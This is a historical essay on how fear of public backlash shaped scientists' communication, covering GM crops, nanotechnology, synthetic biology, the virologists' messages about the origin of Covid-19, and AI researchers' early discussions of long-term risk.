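Many leaders of nanotechnology feared a backlash because they had just seen European shoppers, supermarkets and governments turn against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. Scientists insert genes into these crops so that the plants will, for example, resist pests or survive weedkiller. Many scientists blamed the backlash on ignorance and alarming stories, and resolved to protect the next technology from both. They were right that the backlash had done great damage, but research on the public gave little support to their explanation.

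### Europe turns against engineered crops

In early 1996 the industry had little reason to expect trouble. The European Commission approved imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller it sold. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes sold well in two large British supermarkets. But that March the British government had announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, might have passed from cattle to people. When the first GM soya arrived in November, mixed with ordinary soya, Greenpeace began a campaign across Europe.

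Few people in Britain paid much attention to GM food until August 1998, when the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that a GM vegetable had shown signs of harming animals in tests. Other scientists disputed the claim, but from February 1999 GM food was in the news for months. Customers called the supermarkets in large numbers. By July, three of the biggest chains had removed every product with GM ingredients from their shelves, and most other large food sellers followed. The European Union approved no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 ministers from five countries said they would suspend approvals. *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (Phillips, 2003) describes how opponents also sabotaged research sites and attacked companies.

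*Biotechnology and the European public* reports results from the November 1999 Eurobarometer, a large opinion survey. Opposition to GM food had grown, but Europeans still supported medical uses of the same techniques.

### The tomato question

Many of the scientists and officials involved explained the backlash with the deficit model. Marris and colleagues often heard them cite a Eurobarometer question that asked whether this statement was true or false: "Ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do." Thirty-five per cent of Europeans answered correctly, 35 per cent wrongly, and 30 per cent said they did not know. People who quoted the result often said that 70 per cent of the public thought ordinary tomatoes had no genes. That was twice the share who had answered wrongly, and even with the "don't knows" included, the total was only 65 per cent.

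For PABE, a project funded by the European Commission, Marris and colleagues held 55 focus-group sessions on genetically modified crops in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in 1998 and 1999. The participants knew little about genetics and readily said so, but few of their worries depended on mistakes about genes. They relied on ordinary knowledge that bees fly from field to field, that people do not follow rules perfectly, and that companies and regulators had handled earlier problems badly. They thought BSE showed how such institutions normally behave, while officials tended to treat it as an unusual disaster that had destroyed public trust.

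The researchers list twelve main questions that came up in the groups, and teaching people about tomato genes would not have answered any of them. Three are directly about whether anyone had assessed the risks, long-term effects and remaining uncertainties. Most of the others are about benefits and accountability. People wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who would gain from them, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told shoppers before the food went on sale. They also asked whether regulators could stand up to large companies and who would be responsible for any harm.

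The participants assumed that scientists could not foresee every effect of a new technology, and they did not insist on zero risk. They became suspicious when officials denied being uncertain. If that reaction was typical, officials who played down uncertainty to prevent a backlash helped to cause one.

Focus groups cannot show how many people in a country hold a view, and some of the PABE researchers had criticised the deficit model for years. But they had expected large differences between countries and found hardly any, which suggests they were not simply finding what they were looking for. The Eurobarometer also showed no simple relation between what people knew about genetics and whether they accepted GM food.

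People in Spain, where there was little public controversy, had much the same doubts about institutions as people in Britain, where GM food had dominated the news. The doubts the study found therefore cannot be the whole reason for the backlash. Campaigns, press coverage and politics must have helped turn a common unease into boycotts in some places but not others.

The way governments regulated the crops may have encouraged scientists to think the argument was about safety. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006), which drew on interviews with ten leading figures from the GM debate, describes how the official British committee assessed the direct effects of one crop at a time and left almost no room for wider questions about GM farming. A former chair of the committee acknowledged that this narrow focus caused difficulties. Because risk assessment was the only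 official route for objections, people who disliked corporate control of food had to argue about health and wildlife. Scientists who heard those arguments could easily conclude that better safety data would end the dispute.

### From "wow" to "yuck"

Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist, wanted her field to avoid the crop companies' mistakes. On 9 April 2003 she told a U.S. House of Representatives committee that the GM food industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She said the backlash had cost the industry billions in future revenue although nobody had sound evidence of a threat.

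Colvin opened with *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about swarms of tiny robots that hunt living things. She called it science fiction, but said the public relations nightmare it might cause frightened her as much as the robots might frighten laypeople. Others feared a film more than the book. Phillips repeated a report that a film had already been shot, and a commentator on Big Think imagined that any film of *Prey* would be the "perfect storm" for nanotechnology's image. No such film had come out by 2006, when the physicist Richard Jones discussed insiders' alarm about it in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* on Soft Machines.

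In July 2003, the Physics World editorial *Nano threats and challenges* called a rejection of nanotechnology like that of GM food the "nightmare scenario" for scientists. It advised them to take the public's worries seriously and not to make glib remarks about bacteria being self-copying machines too. But it predicted that opposition would start to fade if researchers could show that nanotechnology was safe, a view close to the deficit model.

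Colvin had a better explanation, which was that the crop companies had failed to produce and share safety data. She told Phillips that Monsanto had made things worse by breaking off discussions with its critics. She wanted nanotechnology to copy the Human Genome Project, which had set aside up to 5 per cent of its budget to study its ethical, legal and social effects.

A 2003 act of Congress required research on nanotechnology's social effects. The historian Cyrus Mody thinks Congress included this requirement largely to help scientists counter the novel *Prey* and Bill Joy's essay in Wired. But in *The larger world of nano* (2008), Mody writes that some directors of research centres reportedly worried that these studies would themselves create a backlash by drawing attention to risks instead of benefits. He heard this second-hand and gives no names or numbers, so the worry may not have been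 common.

### Nanophobia-phobia

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, described the wow-to-yuck curve as a folk theory, a generalisation that people base on some experience and act on without checking it systematically. He thought insiders had an exaggerated fear that the public was, or soon would be, terrified of nanotechnology, and he called this fear nanophobia-phobia.

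*Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a commentary on Rip's article, describes a similar finding from his 1982 research on attitudes to chemistry. The public liked chemistry less than chemists did, but much more than chemists expected.

He also argued that the wow-to-yuck curve misrepresents the history of genetic engineering, because the technology had critics from the beginning. The council hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, twenty years before GM soya reached Europe, supports him. But the curve describes GM tomato paste fairly well, since British shoppers bought it without fuss until the controversy of 1999.

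Rip's claim about nanotechnology was easier to test. In a 2006 survey, 42 per cent of Americans had never heard of it and another 27 per cent knew just a little, as McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, reports. The following year Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared the views of 1,015 American adults with those of 363 leading American nanotechnology researchers. Mody gives the share of each group that expected various harms:

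| Possible harm | Public (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44 | 30 |
| Loss of American jobs | 38 | 6 |
| A new arms race | 33 | 15 |
| New health problems | 20 | 30 |

The researchers were more worried about health than the public was, although insiders had expected people to panic about toxic particles. Laypeople worried more about the other three harms, which toxicology could not rule out. An earlier survey by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie found the same order of concern. About 32 per cent of its respondents feared a loss of privacy, 24 per cent feared an arms race and 19 per cent feared breathing in particles. Many respondents in these surveys had barely heard of nanotechnology, so their answers were probably first impressions that could easily change.

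*Prey* does not seem to have done much damage to public opinion of nanotechnology either. Mody cites a survey in which people who knew the book had more favourable views of nanotechnology than others, though they were somewhat less willing to trust the field's business leaders. The book may not have caused those views, because people who already like technology are more likely to read a thriller about it.

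### What happens when people learn more

The surveys also found that people who knew more about nanotechnology tended to like it more. This seemed to favour the deficit model, because it suggested that the public would come to accept the technology as they learned about it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment with about 1,800 Americans, which they published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

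Researchers gave some participants balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, gave others none, and compared the two groups' opinions. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand, yet 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The information polarised opinion by making people who valued individual freedom and respected social hierarchy more likely to think the benefits were greater, and people who valued equality and community more likely to think the risks were. People who already knew about nanotechnology mostly held individualist, hierarchical values, which could explain both their interest in the subject and their approval of it.

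*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes later experiments in which participants tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, regardless of the position that expert took. Participants' opinions moved closer together when they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides. In another experiment, participants who were told that nanotechnology could protect people from frightening hazards, such as arsenic in groundwater, came to think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because they associated it with their anxiety about those hazards. Kahan and Rejeski acknowledge that the experts and the setting were artificial, but the results suggest that talking only about benefits may not win people over.

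Kahan's work undermines the deficit model, which attributes public opposition to ignorance, but it does not show that scientists had nothing to fear. He and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM crops, with the public divided by values rather than ignorance. So far, their prediction has been too pessimistic.

### The case for being afraid

Nanotechnologists could not have concluded from calm surveys that they were safe from a backlash. Sales of GM tomato paste in 1997 suggested that British shoppers did not mind GM food, but two years later supermarkets were removing it from their shelves. The losses were also large and lasting. Volker ter Meulen, who chaired a working group for the world's science academies, wrote in 2014 that exaggerated fears of genetic modification had led to excessively cautious rules and "a block on innovation".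 Marris (2015), in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, quotes him as a typical example of the fear she criticises, but he was describing something that had happened. Colvin's proposed insurance against such losses, 5 per cent of the research budget, was cheap by comparison.

Scientists still had to decide whether GM crops were the right precedent. In *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005), the anthropologist Chris Toumey points out that Americans had almost no history of reacting to nanotechnology, so people had to borrow lessons from other technologies. He shows how easy it is to find precedents for opposite conclusions. Smalley thought the comparison with crops was overdone, since nobody was asking people to eat nanotechnology. Some social scientists were also too quick to expect a crisis. Mody writes that when a German cleaning product called Magic Nano was recalled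 in 2006, many of them wrongly assumed that the backlash had begun.

Scientists had good reason to fear a backlash after what had happened to GM crops, but they were wrong about its cause. They blamed public ignorance, so they responded with more reassurance. If people rejected GM food because they could not tell who would benefit or who would be responsible for harm, the remedy was for companies to publish their data, label their products and accept liability.

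### Research on toxic particles

Scientists had good reasons to test nanoparticles whatever the public thought. Chemical reactions take place at a particle's surface, and a gram of particles 10 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of particles 10 micrometres across. A substance that is harmless in bulk can therefore behave differently as a fine powder. Colvin told Congress that a silver bracelet is safe to wear, but that people who swallow nanoscale silver can turn blue. She added that anyone who had used sunscreen in the past year had probably put nanoscale ceramics on their skin, and that nobody knew whether this mattered.

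Fear of a backlash helped Colvin argue for toxicology research. In March 2003 she told Phillips that toxicology, which then received almost nothing, should eventually get about 10 per cent of nanotechnology spending. Smalley saw no need for special vigilance, and Mihail Roco, who directed the NNI, thought it premature to discuss speculative risks. Colvin warned the House committee that scientists justified their funding by stressing the "wow", and that research which found problems was "not widely pursued or rewarded". If she was right, the field needed outside pressure to study its own hazards, and fear of a public rejection like the one the crop companies had faced provided some.

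The money did increase, but by less than the NNI said. The NNI claimed to have spent $68 million on health, safety and environmental research in 2006. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, checked the list and found that $55 million should not have been counted and another $8 million had been left out, which makes the total about $21 million. The 11 per cent that the NNI reportedly spent on health and the environment in 2004 may have been inflated in the same way. Colvin had asked Congress for an advisory panel that could separate studies of nanotechnology's harms from projects that used it to clean up the environment.

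Some researchers were confident about safety without having looked at the evidence. Around 2005, Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed nanoscientists, mostly physicists and chemists. None was particularly worried about the risks, and several insisted that activists and Luddites had invented them. Nearly all got their information on toxicity from newspapers and television, and only one had read any peer-reviewed work on it. Yet they considered the public irrational for forming opinions from the same sources, which Mody calls a double standard.

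Stanley Williams, the Hewlett-Packard researcher who called public opposition the field's biggest danger, argued in Physics Today that nanoparticles had always existed. "If nanostructures by their very existence were harmful, we wouldn't be here," he said. But humans could have survived even if nanoparticles harmed some of them. The same article includes images of cells damaged by tiny particles of diesel exhaust.

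Insiders' beliefs about the risk also affected how they worked. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, surveyed 82 laboratories and companies around the world that made nanomaterials. Forty-three per cent said that their materials posed no special risks, 30 per cent described some, and 15 per cent did not know or lacked the information to say. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the air and surfaces of their workplaces and to treat nanomaterial waste separately, though some of them may have handled more dangerous materials. But if a laboratory was confident because it dismissed activists, and not because it had tested its materials, its workers were the first people exposed to any danger.

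There is little sign that fear of backlash led the field as a whole to lower its estimate of this danger, and researchers may have drifted towards greater worry. None of Powell's interviewees was worried, but two years later 30 per cent of the researchers in the Scheufele survey expected new health problems. The two studies used different methods and samples, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Mody thinks researchers had absorbed anxieties about toxicity from policy debates. New laboratory results had also appeared, but they probably explain little of the change if most researchers read as little toxicology as Powell's interviewees did.

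Other risks received less attention because of the focus on toxicity. For 2009 the NNI planned to spend $76.4 million on health, safety and environmental research, and $40.7 million on education, public outreach and all other social questions combined. Mody supports the toxicity research for its own sake, but suggests that natural scientists concentrated on the risks they knew how to study. The public was more concerned about surveillance and jobs.

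### Synthetic biologists inherit the fear

Synthetic biologists redesign living things, for example so that yeast makes drugs. Their field developed after the crop controversy. *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* (2020) reports that British officials had that controversy in mind when they considered how to govern the field. In 2009 a British government research funder listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to it. Claire Marris, who had led the PABE study, worked alongside synthetic biologists for five years and named this fear of the public's fear "synbiophobia-phobia", after Rip's term.

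She found the deficit model still in use. American pollsters asked people for their views on synthetic biology before and after giving them a short description of it. They expected the description to make people more favourable, but it made them slightly less so. When the same thing happened again, with a larger effect, the pollsters changed their label for the second set of answers from "informed" to "post-information". Even so, 61 per cent of respondents in 2013 wanted the research to continue, while 34 per cent wanted a ban until scientists understood the risks better.

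In Britain, two research funders paid for discussions with 129 members of the public, who met three times for a total of 14 hours. Their main questions were much like those of the PABE groups ten years earlier: what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what the scientists would gain, what else it might do, and how they knew they were right. The funders announced that most people supported the research with conditions. Marris argues that the funders treated those conditions as a request for tighter safety rules and well-intentioned scientists, and overlooked complaints about who sets the research agenda.

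Marris had a personal stake in this argument. She and a colleague were asked to write a chapter called "Acceptability" for a government plan. They persuaded the organisers to rename it, but the published version had a "Public acceptability" heading. She also credits synthetic biologists with consulting the public earlier than other fields had. But the funder's own document clearly shows that it saw public fear as a threat.

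Marris's most direct evidence of a gap between what scientists said in public and in private comes from *The seeing watchmaker*, an article she wrote with Nikolas Rose. The two social scientists say they routinely heard synthetic biologists discuss the complexities and uncertainties of their work with great subtlety. The same people often omitted these when they spoke to journalists or took part in official public dialogues, which left the most vocal critics to explain the difficulties. Scientists simplify for lay audiences for many reasons, and Marris and Rose do not show that fear was the main one. But the PABE groups had become suspicious when experts denied uncertainty, so omitting it was a poor way to avoid another backlash. The scientists still discussed the uncertainties among themselves, which suggests that they had not come to believe the simpler public version.

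## Virologists, engineered viruses and the origin of Covid-19, 2011 to 2023

Marris and Rose knew what synthetic biologists said in private because they worked alongside them. The record of virologists' private discussions is much fuller, because congressional investigators obtained messages that several of them exchanged before and after publishing an influential paper on the origin of Covid-19. By then, virologists had argued for years over whether some of their experiments were too dangerous to do.

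### Flu viruses that spread between mammals

In 2011 two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. Grady (2012) reported in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that the journals *Science* and *Nature* planned to leave out some of the details.

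On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reported 39 signatories. In their letter, quoted in Lab Manager's *Scientists Voluntarily Pause Controversial Research*, they wrote that organisations and governments needed time to work out how to handle the "opportunities and challenges" the research had created. They also accepted that they had to explain the benefits and the safety measures clearly.

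*The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research*, a later article calling for the work to resume, mentions only the second of these purposes. By that account, the researchers already thought the work safe enough and needed time to persuade everyone else, which is close to the deficit model. But they then extended the pause so that governments could review the safety conditions, and it lasted about a year. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues ended it, saying that some countries had met its aims and others soon would. Nothing suggests that they privately thought the experiments more dangerous than they said.

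Fouchier, Kawaoka and a government adviser modelled the pause partly on the 1974 moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. But the flu researchers already had their main results when they stopped, whereas the biologists of 1974 gave up experiments before anyone had assessed the danger.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House imposed the next pause, halting new funding for experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. The government lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure. When Covid-19 appeared two years later, virologists therefore knew from recent experience that they could lose funding over worries about laboratory safety.

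### From suspicion to publication

At the end of January 2020 Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research in California told Anthony Fauci, director of the American government's institute for infectious diseases, that the new coronavirus might be engineered. Andersen wrote in an email that he and three colleagues found the genome "inconsistent with expectations from evolutionary theory". A congresswoman read the email aloud at a 2023 hearing of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, published in transcript as *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up* (2023).

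On 1 February Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, held a conference call about the genome with Fauci, Andersen and about ten others. Fauci wrote in his diary that only two of the scientists supported a natural origin and that the rest thought the virus might have been deliberately engineered, according to NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes*.

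A laboratory origin could mean at least three things. Someone might have engineered the virus, it might have changed while researchers were growing it in cell cultures, or a researcher might have caught an unaltered natural virus while studying it. Evidence from the genome can count against engineering without making the last possibility less likely.

On 17 March Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Edward Holmes, Robert Garry and Ian Lipkin published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", but also that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the theories of the virus's natural or accidental origin. Andersen was more definite in a statement to the press, quoted in Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*: "We can firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2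 originated through natural processes."

In July 2023 House Republicans released many of the scientists' private messages, apparently by accident, as The Intercept (2023) reported. Rand Paul's Senate office published many more in July 2026. The table compares what the scientists privately thought was likely with what they or officials said publicly.

| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
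| 1 February 2020 | Most people on the call think engineering possible | Nothing |
| 4 February 2020 | A draft report rules out deliberate engineering "with a high degree of confidence", but finds the data consistent with a laboratory origin | Nothing |
| 17 March 2020 | Andersen is "highly skewed towards 'natural'", as he recalled in June | The paper appears |
| April 2020 | Andersen is "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved" | Fauci cites the paper at the White House |
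| 11 June 2020 | Andersen puts the odds at 70/30 and Holmes at 80/20, then 90/10 | The paper's wording stands |
| 21 September 2021 | Andersen says that a newly leaked grant proposal should not "be dismissed out of hand" | The paper's wording stands |
| 11 July 2023 | | Andersen and Garry swear that they stand by the paper |

Andersen posted the first two sets of odds after a video call and labelled them only with a picture of a bat. The Senate committee that Paul chairs interprets them as the odds of a natural origin versus a laboratory origin, and that interpretation fits the conversation before the call.

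### The case that fear hardened the wording

On 2 February 2020, the day after the conference call, Rambaut wrote to his colleagues about the "shit show" that would follow if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested they say that, with no evidence of engineering, they could not tell natural evolution from an escape and were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this a very reasonable conclusion, adding that he hated politics being injected into science but that it was "impossible not to". The date of Rambaut's message comes from the Daily Wire's *Scientists Agreed To Downplay Chinese Lab Leak Theory*.

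This is awkward for the paper's authors because Rambaut said that the evidence could not settle the matter, and he gave a diplomatic reason for choosing a natural origin. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, had a similar worry. According to a congressman who quoted him at the hearing, Collins feared that the laboratory theory would do "great potential harm to science and international harmony". Collins had been on the call but did not co-write the paper.

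Later messages concern virologists' reputations more directly. Pielke quotes several from May 2020 in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, a hostile commentary on the 2026 release. Holmes told Andersen that the paper had done "a MASSIVE favour" to Ralph Baric, an American who had worked on coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because without it he would be "really in the cross-hairs". Five days later Holmes said that they had been among the first to raise the possibility of a laboratory escape, "although I obviously can't say that".

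The messages of September 2021 followed the leak of a rejected 2018 proposal to alter bat coronaviruses, with the Wuhan institute and Baric's laboratory as partners. Rambaut wrote that "we just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence". After Andersen listed the comparisons the group should make, Rambaut advised them to "stay off email", or to "carefully curate some emails" for people who requested public records. Pielke concludes that the authors never believed their own paper.

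### The authors' defence

Andersen and Garry gave a different account under oath in July 2023. Andersen testified that he had first hypothesized that the virus was engineered because some of its features looked unique, but the group then found the same features in related coronaviruses. He dropped that hypothesis fairly quickly, was for a time "quite convinced" that the virus might have come from a laboratory culture, and later decided that the evidence did not support that either. He pointed out that 45 days passed between the call and publication, not three, as some members of Congress had said.

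Garry said that the most important new data came from pangolins, scaly mammals that carry a related coronavirus. Part of that virus closely matched a part of the Covid-19 virus that had looked suspicious, which showed that this part could arise naturally. Garry had written in an email in early February that he could not see how another of the virus's features would arise naturally. He testified that he had been playing devil's advocate in that email, one of hundreds.

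Critics had emphasized Andersen's remark in another email that the group was "trying to disprove any type of lab theory". He replied that scientists test a hypothesis by trying to disprove it, and that this hypothesis was his own. He also denied that Fauci had asked for a particular answer. He said Fauci had told him that if he thought the virus came from a laboratory, he should write a paper saying so. Garry testified that Fauci and Collins mostly listened on the call. An article from Sorbonne University dismisses the story that Fauci ordered a cover-up as speculation.

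The virologist Felicia Goodrum, who was not involved, told NPR that changing one's mind as data arrive is "absolutely fundamental to the way science is done". She is right, and it was not improper for the group to suspect engineering on 1 February and reject it on 17 March.

### What the dates support

New evidence explains well why the virologists changed their view on whether the virus was engineered. Comparing a genome with those of related viruses can take only hours, so a reversal by 4 February is not suspicious in itself, even though Rambaut had raised the diplomatic problem two days earlier.

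The broader claim, that no laboratory scenario was plausible, is harder to explain in this way. On 4 February the group still thought the data were consistent with a laboratory origin. After they submitted the paper on 17 February, a reviewer expressed surprise that they had not refuted a laboratory origin, which the reviewer thought new pangolin sequences would make extremely unlikely. Andersen answered that the reviewer was wrong, because the sequences did not "refute a lab origin". His answer is compatible with Garry's testimony, since the pangolin virus could show that such features arise naturally but not that nobody had carried a natural virus into a laboratory. But the pangolin data therefore cannot have justified ruling out every kind of laboratory accident.

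Holmes and his co-authors may have had other reasons. Holmes argued in June that coronaviruses cross between species all the time and that several had recently infected people. That was a good reason to favour a natural origin, but virologists already knew it in January. The reviewer's surprise may also have led them to use firmer wording, even if no one was thinking about China.

Andersen privately recalled that he was "highly skewed towards 'natural'" when he wrote the paper. Pielke does not quote this recollection, which counts heavily against his conclusion. Andersen was admitting doubts to close colleagues, so he had little reason to pretend, and he said in the same exchange that he still believed the virus was natural. But leaning strongly towards one answer is a weaker position than finding every alternative implausible. The April message, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes,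 suggests that he still took laboratory culture seriously within weeks of publication. His public and private views in March therefore probably did differ, but only modestly.

On 11 June Andersen wrote that the paper had been "pretty strong in saying 'there's no way'" and that he now had "less confidence in that statement". He had learned of earlier research that troubled him. He was also surprised that most scientists he talked to thought a link to the laboratory likely, including some who did similar experiments. If his impression was accurate, many experts were keeping quiet about their doubts while officials cited the paper.

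The authors' own beliefs did not move closer to their public message in those months, since Andersen became less sure of it after defending it to "a ton of scientists" and policymakers. Rambaut's wish to "re-convince ourselves" in 2021 sounds more like such a shift. But a few minutes earlier he had written that if they found anything suspicious, it was "better that we say it and then address it", and the group began comparing genomes that morning. By 2023 they also had new evidence from the Wuhan market, so their renewed confidence does not need a psychological explanation.

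Andersen told Congress in written testimony, which Pielke quotes, that later evidence had "only" further supported the paper's conclusion. He did not mention that he had moved "much more towards the middle" in June 2020.

The group did not always treat arguments equally. In May 2020 a BBC correspondent forwarded a critique from an anonymous molecular biologist, which Andersen mocked and decided not to answer. Within three weeks Andersen raised a similar concern himself. When he offered to list everything that bothered him, Holmes sensibly asked for a column of possible natural explanations, but nobody had asked for a column of possible laboratory explanations when the group was writing the paper.

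Their accusers have also quoted selectively. Paul publicised a diary entry in which Fauci wrote that the market was not the source of the outbreak, but left out his next remark, that the virus had jumped from animals to humans somewhere. A House report quoted Farrar calling a scientific paper a "how-to manual" for building the virus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *With final report on pandemic, House GOP fully embraces COVID conspiracy-mongering* (2024), the report cut his opening words, "At first glance".

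The messages show the scientists holding back their views most clearly on future research, rather than on the origin of Covid-19. On 23 May 2020 Holmes considered a project to catalogue huge numbers of animal viruses and find out which could infect people. He thought it would require hundreds of thousands of risky experiments, and that this was surely "now an unacceptable risk" even if Covid-19 had a natural origin. Garry said that the point needed "to see the light of day", but Holmes did not know how to make it without "encouraging the lab escape crowd". Andersen replied, "Exactly - that's why I haven't said anything."

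In this case, the scientists said they kept quiet because they feared the public's reaction, and they took the danger they kept quiet about seriously regardless of what had happened in Wuhan. Their silence had ended by the 2023 hearing, where Andersen said that laboratories should reconsider their safety practices for coronaviruses, and Garry thought that studies of wild coronaviruses should probably move to stricter containment.

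### The evidence on the origin in 2026

Most published evidence favours an animal source. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two studies from 2022 that found the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wildlife. Michael Worobey, who worked on the studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. That figure depends on the known cases being a fair sample, and critics point out that the Chinese government supplied incomplete data. A 2024 study found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. Nobody has found an infected animal there, because the market was cleared before anyone could test the animals most likely to carry the virus.

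Some American intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident, with low to moderate confidence, and the House subcommittee concluded in late 2024 that a leak was the most likely explanation. The World Health Organization's advisory group reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin. Twenty-three of its members repeated that judgment the following February in *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026), according to The Navhind Times' *Where did COVID-19 come from?*

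Fauci refused to answer the Senate committee's questions in July 2026, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and the committee voted to hold him in contempt. In August, Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) warned that the lack of an answer could breed more distrust of institutions. The WHO group had said in 2025 that it never received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak, and that the origin would remain inconclusive until that information or other data appeared.

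## AI researchers and the fear of alarm, 2008 to 2022

The virologists' private views survive in their messages, while thousands of AI researchers have given theirs since 2016 in surveys that did not publish their names. Many put the probability of human extinction higher than the field's official statements suggested.

AI researchers had an unusual reason to dislike alarm. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to keep its promises, and the council slashed funding for the field. Another boom ended in much the same way in the late 1980s. Researchers call these collapses AI winters. They came from disappointment and had little to do with public fear, but they made researchers wary of warnings as well as boasts. Warning that machines might escape human control can also raise expectations, because it implies that machines will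 become very powerful.

Researchers were also tired of seeing AI compared to films. Newspapers often illustrated articles about the dangers of AI with the killer robot from *The Terminator*, and scientists who took those dangers seriously risked sounding like science fiction fans.

### A panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. The 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became prominent sceptics about the risks of AI.

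The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the organisers chose the site partly for its association with the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. But they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought that any sense of urgency came from non-experts who had been reading books such as *The Singularity Is Near*.

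One of the panel's subgroups considered the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical about this, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and directing their attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This came close to narrowing the discussion to less alarming risks, and it relied on the deficit model, which assumes that the public is afraid because it lacks information.

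The panelists recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems and warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make more dangerous computer viruses. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and the chairs wrote that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely one was. So they proposed reassuring the public about a probability they thought still needed study. They gave little argument for this reassurance beyond the field's slow pace. That was a good reason in 2009 to expect no catastrophe soon, but it had little bearing on what would happen if machines eventually became much more capable.

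The panel's scepticism seems to have been sincere. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2015, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Horvitz told the BBC in January 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI. But David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup, wrote on his blog in 2014 that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that it seemed prudent to think about how to make it friendly. He may have changed his mind since 2009, or the panel's opinions may have varied more than its summary showed.

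Selman reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that took perception for granted, and they could now connect those methods to the real world. He admitted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks that made it possible. The new evidence therefore came before the new attitude, as it would if the change of mind was honest. The progress also showed that AI researchers had been poor judges of how fast their field would move.

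### A letter about "potential pitfalls"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, gathered AI researchers and people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out. Tegmark wrote in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) that he wanted to bring research on AI safety into the mainstream.

The institute then published an open letter, which thousands of people signed. It described the steady progress of AI research and the possibility of ending disease and poverty. It recommended research on how to gain these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it did not mention extinction.

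Some of the people behind the letter had already been much blunter. In May 2014 Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks.

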